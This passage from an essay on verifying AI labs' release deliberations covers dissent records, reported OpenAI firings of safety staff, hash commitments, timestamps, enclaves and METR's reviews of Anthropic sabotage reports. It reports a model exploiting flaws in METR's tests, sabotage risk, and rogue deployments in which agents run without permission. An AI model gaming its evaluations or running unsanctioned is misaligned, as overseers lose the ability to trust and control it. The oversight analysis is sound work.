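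OpenAI also promised to block future launches over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good. This promise is useful because outsiders can ask for an example. A launch that OpenAI delayed because testers had a bad feeling about it would show that the promise has affected its decisions. If OpenAI can't name one after dozens of launches, outsiders should suspect that it still puts metrics ahead of testers' impressions.

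### Does publicity silence people?

Dissent records are good evidence of deliberation, but people may stop dissenting if they expect every record to be published.

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee. Staff had taped its meetings for years to help them write the minutes, but most members did not know that the Fed also kept typed transcripts. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the committee then agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would ever read it with what they said once they knew the public would.

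Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from both periods to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. Members became less likely to do so after 1993. The votes had been public all along, so the change in publicity affected the discussion in particular.

Other things changed at about the same time, including the membership and the state of the economy. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) tried to account for this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They studied 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, and used software to sort what members said into 40 topics. They then compared how much newer members and veterans changed after 1993. Newer members have more of a reputation left to build, so publicity should affect them more. Anything that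 affected all members equally, such as a recession, should cancel out.

Hansen and colleagues found good and bad effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more figures, as if they had prepared harder. When it debated what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth. Newer members also became more influential after 1993, measured by how far other members later took up the topics they had raised. The researchers concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

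The two studies are broadly compatible, since publicity can both make speakers better prepared and reduce open disagreement. For a lab, the loss of disagreement matters more, because a release decision may depend on one person saying something unwelcome. At the Fed, a five-year delay did not prevent that loss, and AI staff have more to fear than central bankers because a lab can fire them much more easily. It seems better to show the full objections to a few trusted outsiders and tell the public only how many there were and what they led to. However, central bankers are an unusual group, and nobody has run the same comparison at an AI lab.

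### OpenAI's dismissals

Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. At the end of September or start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

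OpenAI says the three employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claims that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published details of any violation.

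The three call this a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff never removed that access although she asked them to. In a letter on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press, and warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

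Later reports added a possible reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also says that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would make any company nervous about leaks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. The messages in those chats might have settled the argument in favour of either side.

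Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They could learn a lot from the date OpenAI opened its investigation, the text of the rules, and how it has treated staff who broke the same rules but hadn't annoyed anyone. Firing three safety staff over a misdirected document would look like retaliation if OpenAI usually gives a warning for one, but its account would be more plausible if it usually fires people for this. Constantin reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked some of these questions in a letter of 29 October, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' emailed warnings. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. The public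 facts don't yet prove this, and it is the view one would expect from Koch, whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers.

The firings weaken OpenAI's dissent records whoever is right about them, because the remaining staff will decide whether to object based on what they believe happened. Suppose the chance that an objector puts an objection in writing falls from 80% to 40%. The chance that four objectors all leave no record then rises from 0.2% to 13%. A blank dissent record from OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence that nobody objected if it dates from after October 2026. A written objection from the same period deserves more weight than an earlier one, since its author probably thought it carried some risk. OpenAI could restore some confidence in its records by letting an outsider see the evidence against the three, and by pointing to people who have objected since and done well.

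### What the law protects

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the conversations at the centre of this dispute. The rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, or use a contract to prevent such reports. METR and Redwood Research are not among the listed recipients. If any of the three also raised serious concerns with their managers, the law might cover those reports.

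The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off would not qualify. Neither would a salesperson who knew the lab had promised customers a launch date before the tests were finished, although that is some of the best evidence an outsider could get. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but launching a model without deliberating isn't necessarily illegal.

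When the rules apply, an employee who sues has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons, which will be difficult if it fired the employee without putting its reasons in writing.

Labs used to have more power to silence people after they left. Saunders describes exit agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who dissented could have lost their job and then faced pressure to sign one. OpenAI backed down in 2024 after the agreements became public. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and other labs asked companies for four commitments to protect critics, in an open letter covered by VentureBeat's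 *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. One was to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

SB 53 requires part of this. Large developers must give the employees it covers an anonymous internal channel for reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates also help outsiders, because the lab and the employee each have dated copies. If the lab later claims that it dealt with a concern before launch, the employee can check this against their copies.

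## Proving when a record was made and that it has not changed

An employee who keeps dated copies of a lab's replies can expose the lab if it later changes its story, but most of a lab's records have no copy outside the company. Although Marlow's criteria sheet is dated 2 April, Marlow typed that date itself and keeps the file on its own servers. There is an easy way for Marlow to prove that the sheet existed on 2 April and that nobody has edited it since, without showing the sheet to anyone.

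### How common backdating was

The best evidence on backdating comes from stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. If the company falsely dates the grant to an earlier day, when the price was lower, the executive gets a discount and the company can hide the cost.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* against two former Apple executives, Apple and Steve Jobs agreed on a grant of 7.5 million stock options on 18 December 2001, when the shares closed at $21.01. Apple dated the grant 19 October, when the shares had closed at $18.30, and so left $20.3 million of expenses out of its accounts. The SEC alleged that in January 2002 Apple's general counsel had staff write minutes for a special board meeting on 19 October that never took place, and then certified them as accurate. She settled without admitting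 or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's notice *Nancy R. Heinen*.

Researchers can estimate how often companies backdated stock option grants because backdating leaves a pattern in share prices. Companies that choose the date afterwards pick a day when the price was low, so the price tends to fall before the official date and rise after it. Erik Lie found this pattern in 5,977 grants to CEOs between 1992 and 2002, according to the later paper *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants*.

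Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, turned the pattern into a number. They compared each share's return in the 20 trading days after a grant with its return in the 20 days before. If every date were honest, the later return should be lower about half the time. If companies manipulated a share *p* of the grants, and the later return was higher for all of those, then the share of grants with a lower later return, *q*, is half of the honest remainder:

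*q* = ½(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*

In 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005, *q* was about 43%, which puts *p* at about 14%. Heron and Lie estimated that 29% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated at least one grant.

On 29 August 2002, the SEC began requiring executives to report stock option grants within two business days. Apple's executives had reported their disputed 2001 grants on an annual form. The table covers the grants that were easiest to backdate, those with no fixed annual date and an exercise price equal to the market price.

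| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

Among grants of all kinds that executives reported within a day, the estimate was only 0.3%. The rule may not explain all of the fall, since American companies came under much more scrutiny after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The comparison between late and punctual reports is also partly circular, because a company that backdates a grant by a month can't report it on time. For the same reason, a long gap between a record's date and its first appearance outside the company should make people suspicious. A lab that wants others to believe its dates should keep that gap to a day at most.

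### Hash commitments

A lab usually can't publish its criteria or test results on the day it writes them. But it can publish a hash commitment that day, which is a short code that commits the lab to a document's exact contents without revealing them.

A hash function is a public recipe that turns any file into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" the code starts with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it starts with 185f8db3. Any change to the file, however small, gives an unrelated code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. (Researchers have managed the latter for some older functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, so a lab shouldn't use those.)

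Marlow would commit to its criteria sheet like this:

1. Save the finished sheet as a file.
2. Have a computer generate a long random value and add it to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the sheet and the random value together.
4. Publish the hash somewhere Marlow can't alter it.
5. Months later, give an outsider the file, including the random value. The outsider computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

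If the two match, the outsider has the same file that Marlow committed to.

The random value stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose Marlow commits to a one-line record with standard wording, in which only three things can vary: which of four decisions Marlow took, how many of 40 networks Tern took over, and how many of 240 requests the filter blocked. That leaves 4 × 41 × 241 = 39,524 possible records. Without the random value, a competitor with a laptop could hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches the commitment. With a 256-bit random value, the competitor would also have to guess one number out of about 10^77, which is far too many to try.

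Anthropic already uses hash commitments for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. It can't describe a flaw publicly until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, so the company published commitments to the details instead. By 2 November its ledger had 7,349 entries.

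Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies exactly what goes into each hash, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces. This precision matters because reopening and saving a document can change the file and therefore its hash. The fields don't include a random value. That is probably fine for a long technical description of a flaw, which nobody could guess word for word, but a lab that copies the format for release decisions should add a random value.

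### Opening one record and keeping three secret

Marlow has four records to protect: the criteria sheet, the test log, Osei's objection with the reply, and the decision record. It could publish a separate hash for each, or it could use a Merkle tree to publish a single hash that covers all four and still reveal any one of them without the others.

| Code | What Marlow hashes to get it |
|---|---|
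| A | Criteria sheet and random value 1 |
| B | Test log and random value 2 |
| C | Objection with reply and random value 3 |
| D | Decision record and random value 4 |
| AB | Codes A and B |
| CD | Codes C and D |
| Root | Codes AB and CD |

Marlow publishes only the root. To reveal the objection later, it gives an outsider the objection, random value 3, and the codes D and AB. The outsider hashes the objection with its random value to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, and then hashes AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, the objection was in the tree when Marlow published the root. D and AB depend on the other records, but the outsider can't learn from them what those records contain.

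The method also works well for large logs. If Marlow makes each of its 5,000 log entries a leaf of a tree, it needs only 13 extra codes to prove that any one entry is in the tree. An outsider can then choose 150 entries at random and check them while the other 4,850 stay private. Marlow must publish the root before it learns which entries the outsider will choose, so it can't edit those entries to look better.

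A single tree can't show the order in which Marlow wrote the records inside it. If Marlow publishes the root on 13 May, that proves all four records existed by then, but Marlow could still have written the criteria sheet on 12 May, after seeing the results. To rule this out, Marlow has to publish a separate commitment to the sheet before testing begins.

### Proving the date

A hash on the lab's own website proves little about dates, because the lab can edit the page. In May 2026, Anthropic described its ledger as a way to prove each finding's commitment date. To its credit, Anthropic (2026) had clarified by November that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who needs a reliable date therefore has to find a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time.

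Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to prove a document existed before a certain moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as publishing its hash in a newspaper. To prove that a document was created after a certain moment, its writer must include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then.

Marlow can use both principles to prove the order of its records. If the decision record contains the hash of version 2 of the test report, Marlow can't have finished the record before that version existed. If the record's own hash appears in public on the evening of 13 May, Marlow can't have finished the record later than that. Together, the hashes rule out an approval written before the report and a justification written in June, but they don't prove that anyone read the report.

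*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes timestamps that remain reliable even if the timestamping service is dishonest. In one of their schemes, each new certificate includes a hash of the certificate before it. To backdate a document, someone would have to insert its certificate between two that other customers already hold, which would change every later link in the chain. Haber and Stornetta also promised complete privacy for the documents, because the service receives only hashes. They later founded Surety, a company that began publishing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in the 1990s.

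Most commercial timestamps now follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The lab sends a hash to a company called a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with its digital key and sends it back. This takes about a second. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate, act honestly and protect its key, because a thief with the key could sign any date. A lab can reduce this risk by getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities.

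The signature also has to stay hard to forge for as long as anyone might question the record. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on existing timestamps. They said the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government was already planning to replace older signature methods because of the threat from quantum computers.

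A lab choosing a timestamp today should ask for a post-quantum signature. It should also publish the hash somewhere that many people will keep copies, such as a newspaper, because a printed hash doesn't depend on a signature. For older records, the lab can get a new timestamp that covers both the record and the original timestamp, as long as it does this before forging the original signature becomes practical.

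### Public logs

An append-only log is a list that anyone can check and whose operator can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them. Google engineers designed the best-known example, Certificate Transparency, after hackers obtained fake certificates for major websites in 2011. A browser uses a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Browsers such as Chrome now generally reject certificates that don't appear in public logs, so website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

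Each log is a Merkle tree that keeps growing, and its operator regularly signs the latest root. Anyone can ask for a short proof that a particular entry is in the tree, and another that the latest tree still contains every entry from an earlier one, in the same order. For example, when a log grows from 1,000 entries to 1,200, the second proof fails if the operator has changed any of the first 1,000. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so people who monitor a log need to compare the roots they receive.

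These logs accept only website certificates, but a lab could use Rekor, a public log of the same general design for software signatures. It could also use OpenTimestamps, a free service that ties hashes to the Bitcoin blockchain, which thousands of people keep copies of. Either would cost almost nothing, so cost is not a good reason for a lab to have no commitments.

### What a lab can still fake

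If a lab promptly publishes a commitment to a record in a public log, it practically cannot backdate the record or edit it later. It also cannot pass off new reasons for an old decision as the original ones, though it can still write them in a new document with a new date.

Committing to a record doesn't make it true. Marlow could write on 13 May that its CEO had read the test report when she hadn't, and commit to that false record. The commitment still has some value, because Marlow has to choose its lie before it knows which emails will leak or what former employees will say, and it can't adjust the story afterwards. But a deliberation staged for show would easily pass this check, because its minutes are accurate and their timestamp is genuine.

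A lab can also commit to several versions of a record and reveal only the most favourable one. Suppose Marlow writes four criteria sheets on 2 April and publishes a hash of each among hundreds of others. The release stops if Tern takes over 3 networks under the first sheet, 5 under the second, 8 under the third and 10 under the fourth. Tern takes over 9, so Marlow reveals only the fourth sheet. The date is genuine and nobody has edited the sheet, so Tern appears to have passed.

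A mathematics challenge in February 2026 had a milder version of this problem. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set ten research questions for AI systems and kept their own answers encrypted for a short time. They uploaded the encrypted proofs in advance, to be opened just before midnight on 13 February, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. This committed them to their answers but did not limit how many attempts an AI company could make. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that for some problems it was presenting "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Without that disclosure, readers would have had no way to tell whether a proof was OpenAI's first attempt or one chosen from several.

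The remedy is to number the commitments and publish them on a fixed schedule. Marlow could announce in January that it will publish exactly one root in a named public log every Friday. It would number the roots from 1 and publish each with the number of records in that week's tree. The first record in each tree would be an index that lists all the others by type and by model. If Marlow had no records to commit one week, it would publish the root of a tree that contains only an empty index.

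The criteria sheet of 2 April would go into commitment 14, say, and testing would start only after that. When an outsider later examines the release, Marlow hands over the index for every week since work on Tern began. If index 14 lists four criteria sheets for Tern, the outsider asks to see all of them. If it lists one sheet but the tree holds three records missing from the index, Marlow has to explain them. A sheet that Marlow committed to anywhere else doesn't count. Marlow could still disguise a spare sheet as another kind of record, so the outsider should also open a few records of other kinds at random.

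A lab could rewrite its reasons for a decision within a week, so daily commitments are better around a release. Software can make them automatically.

Numbering also helps outsiders notice when a lab withholds a record, because each numbered commitment shows that a record exists. Anthropic's ledger has part of this benefit because the company never removes a hash, and readers can count the withdrawn entries that stay on the list. But the company doesn't publish hashes on a fixed schedule.

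The strength of a criteria sheet as evidence depends on how the lab committed to it. As an invented example, suppose 60% of labs that deliberated can produce a sheet naming a meaningful result that would have stopped the release, and so can 50% of labs that didn't, because they can write one afterwards. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so an observer who started at 50% should be 55% confident that the lab deliberated. If labs must have publicly committed to the sheet before the tests, perhaps only 20% of those that didn't deliberate can produce one. The ratio then rises to 3, and the observer's confidence rises to 75%. If labs can commit to several sheets and reveal only one, the 20% might rise to 40%, which would lower the observer's confidence to 60%.

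### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

A commitment can show that "9 of 40 networks" has been in Marlow's log since 12 May, but not that the score came from testing Tern. Marlow could have tested a weaker model, or entered the number without running the test. An outsider who can rerun the test doesn't need to trust Marlow. But labs don't want to hand over a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and testers don't want to hand over their questions, because the lab could train the model on them.

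One solution uses trusted hardware. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hashes with a key that nobody can extract, so people elsewhere can check exactly what is running.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing AI models this way. The lab and the tester first check the enclave's signature. The lab then sends in its encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. This statement goes into a public log. The enclave can also serve the model to users and give them proof that each answer came from the model with that test result. This would show whether the lab had released the version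 it tested.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by today's standards, on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that usually run AI models. It handled 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares ordinary processors with graphics chips, before the extra cost of the enclave.) At 1.84 tokens a second, a budget of 100 million tokens, the larger one in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, would take about 21 months. Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%.

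Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they noted that several of these chips couldn't yet share one enclave, which ruled out the largest models, though newer hardware may have removed that limit.

Trusting the hardware is a harder problem. Researchers keep finding ways to break into enclaves, and some attacks require physical access to the machine, which a lab has in its own data centre. A cloud company's enclave is safer in that respect, but everyone has to trust the cloud company. The prototype ran on Amazon's hardware, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a sceptic might not accept its signature on a test of Claude. Repeating the test on several companies' hardware would make the result more believable, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights.

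A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting any hardware. It proves mathematically that a calculation on secret inputs gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about those inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes what such a proof could cover for a language model. The auditor sees the model's design, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the claimed score, but not the weights themselves or any of the intermediate steps.

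These proofs are far too slow for serious tests of large models. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking AI models' outputs, cites one system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate that another system would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. A test of whether a model can break into a network may involve thousands of times as many tokens.

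*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, and the proofs for a small 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. The paper proposes the method for uses that can wait minutes for a proof, such as audits and checks on samples of a model's work, not for live conversations. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually become practical for release decisions too, if an outsider could pick a few short test runs from a committed log and ask the lab to prove only those.

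Both methods can prove that a stated test gave a stated score, but even with faster computers they can't prove that the test was hard enough or that anyone considered the score before the launch.

Labs don't seem to offer the public this kind of proof yet, and none of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall compared did. A lab may use enclaves privately. If an outsider hears that it does, they should ask for the signed statement and check the hashes. For now, it is usually much cheaper for a lab to commit to its logs and let someone it trusts with the model repeat a few tests.

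## Getting an outside party to attest to the process

A lab that trusts an outsider enough to let them repeat its tests can also let them examine how it decided to release the model. The outsider can read emails that the lab wouldn't publish, question the people who took part in the decision, and sign a statement of what they found. For example, the outsider could find out whether Marlow's CEO read the test report before the decision on 13 May, which a hash commitment can't show.

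An outside party's signature alone proves little. QinetiQ, for example, signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. Anyone relying on an attestation needs to know which claims the attester checked, what evidence they saw and when, and what they stood to lose by disagreeing with the lab.

### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 is a good case to study because METR described its process in detail, including a part it didn't finish. From 20 August, a small METR team could question Anthropic's staff about the draft in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let the team ask Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, what it noticed when testing an early version of Opus 4.

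METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a review depends on but that only the lab can confirm. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
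- The model had no known abilities that depended on tools or settings METR lacked.
- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the test results would be misleading.
- Anthropic had not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

The last item is especially useful because it covers omissions. A lab that hides a bad result can normally say later that nobody asked about it, but if the lab has confirmed this item, it has made a false statement. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

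METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. But METR could not publish the answers, which makes them less useful to everyone else. A former employee who reads the review can't tell whether Anthropic confirmed a particular assumption, let alone whether it did so truthfully.

At least one of Anthropic's answers needed correcting. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which matters because Anthropic used that reasoning as evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

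This was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic did the investigation that exposed it. But if METR had only collected the completed checklist, it would have relied on a wrong answer. And if Anthropic still believed that answer in late August, the people who had approved Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 earlier probably didn't have the right one.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers and so couldn't simply repeat them. Anthropic invited volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review, and that person's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

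One interview is a weak check. Suppose the checklist contains a false answer, and one in five of the employees who know the subject would reveal it if asked. One interview would expose it 20% of the time, five interviews 67%, and ten 89%. The reviewer should finish the interviews before the lab circulates its answers, because employees who have read the answers are no longer suitable to interview.

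An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the original issues.

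The fall in the number of issues is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was willing to change its argument, but the number could also have fallen because METR went easy on Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR reports that Anthropic made no changes and that the process did not affect its conclusions or tone. Readers could judge this better if they could see the earlier version. METR (2026) later improved on this for Opus 4.6 by publishing separate reviews of the original report and the revised version, and it recommended that people read the review of the original.

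### Reviews that finish after release

Anthropic had already released both models when METR began its official review in 2025. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026, before METR began its official review of that model. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the model could take over scientific research.

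| Subject of the review | Release | METR received the material | METR finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | May and 5 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |

Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that its policy might impose in future. The report covered models already in use, and Anthropic never presented the 2025 exercise as a check on a release.

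A review that finishes after a release can still show what happened before it. Financial auditors routinely work this way, examining documents from the year just ended. METR saw some evidence of this kind. Anthropic gave it the internal evidence the company had earlier used to determine that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also examined a staff survey Anthropic had reported in the system card for Opus 4.6.

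Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It relied mainly on their answers to rule out a dangerous level of research ability. METR pointed out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that their answers would help it decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

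Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, to clarify their answers. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 below 50% and one without an answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

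This is the closest any of the three reviews came to the release decision. Five of the 16 answers were originally worrying, but none were by the time Anthropic summarised them. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the original answers in the system card. Someone attesting to the process would next ask which count the decision-makers had seen when they approved the release, but METR's review didn't cover that.

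Another problem with late reviews is that the reviewers know how things turned out. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had only the evidence in the original report. It eventually agreed, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research since its release.

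METR was right to judge the risk using all the available evidence, but the people who approved the release on 5 February could not have known how the following weeks would go. For an outsider checking whether Anthropic deliberated, the more important finding is that Anthropic's written evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, even though the conclusion was probably correct. The people who approved the release may have had better evidence than the report contained. Anthropic gave METR some additional evidence privately, which METR found helpful but still not enough.

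METR's agreement that a model's risk is low is weak evidence that the lab deliberated, because most models so far have not been capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose METR would agree with 95% of labs that deliberated and 85% of labs that didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.12, so METR's agreement would raise an observer's confidence that a lab deliberated from 50% to 53%.

### Checking the decision

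Evaluating a model before its release can't by itself show that the lab deliberated. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, with access to the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. The model exploited flaws in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, so its score was hard to interpret. OpenAI needed to know this before release, but METR would have found the same thing at a lab that had already fixed its launch date and planned to ignore the results.

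In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mainly assessed whether the evidence supported the company's conclusions about risk. It did not try to establish when Anthropic had chosen a launch date or who had wanted to delay. Its question about whistleblowing was an exception, as was its 2025 criticism that Anthropic had not spelled out clearly enough which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. Identifying that evidence would help show whether any finding could have stopped a release.

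An attester who wants to check the decision has to ask different questions. Here is what Marlow could ask one to confirm about Tern.

| Claim | How the attester checks it | What would stop them signing |
|---|---|---|
| Public release was still an option on 13 May, and so was a delay | Read the emails between sales and the two customers; look for launch bookings | A contract that penalised Marlow for missing 20 May |
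| The CEO and head of security knew the test results | Check who opened the report; question each of them alone | One of them can't explain what Tern did in the tests |
| Marlow answered R. Osei's objection before deciding | Question Osei alone; compare the test entries of 12 May | Osei remembers a different objection or a later reply |
| Taking over five networks would have stopped public release | Match the criteria sheet to its public hash; look for other sheets | A second sheet with a higher threshold |

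The attester should list the claims they couldn't confirm as well as those they could. It would also help if Marlow brought them in before testing began, so that they could see the criteria sheet and attend the meeting on 13 May. A lab could stage a deliberation for a visitor, but it would find it harder to fake several weeks of earlier emails consistent with it.

Suppose an attester with this much access could confirm all four claims for 60% of labs that deliberated and 8% of labs that didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 7.5, and an observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the lab had deliberated would raise that to 88%. Now suppose the attester read only the documents Marlow chose to provide, and would sign for 90% of labs that deliberated and 60% of labs that didn't. The ratio would be 1.5, and the same observer would end at 60%. The signed statement might be identical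 in both cases, so an attestation needs to describe how the attester did the work.

### Assessing a company instead of a release

Reviewers can avoid the rush before a launch by assessing a whole company at regular intervals. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which non-public details METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

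METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR did not examine particular release decisions, but anyone planning an attestation can still learn from how the companies agreed to the work.

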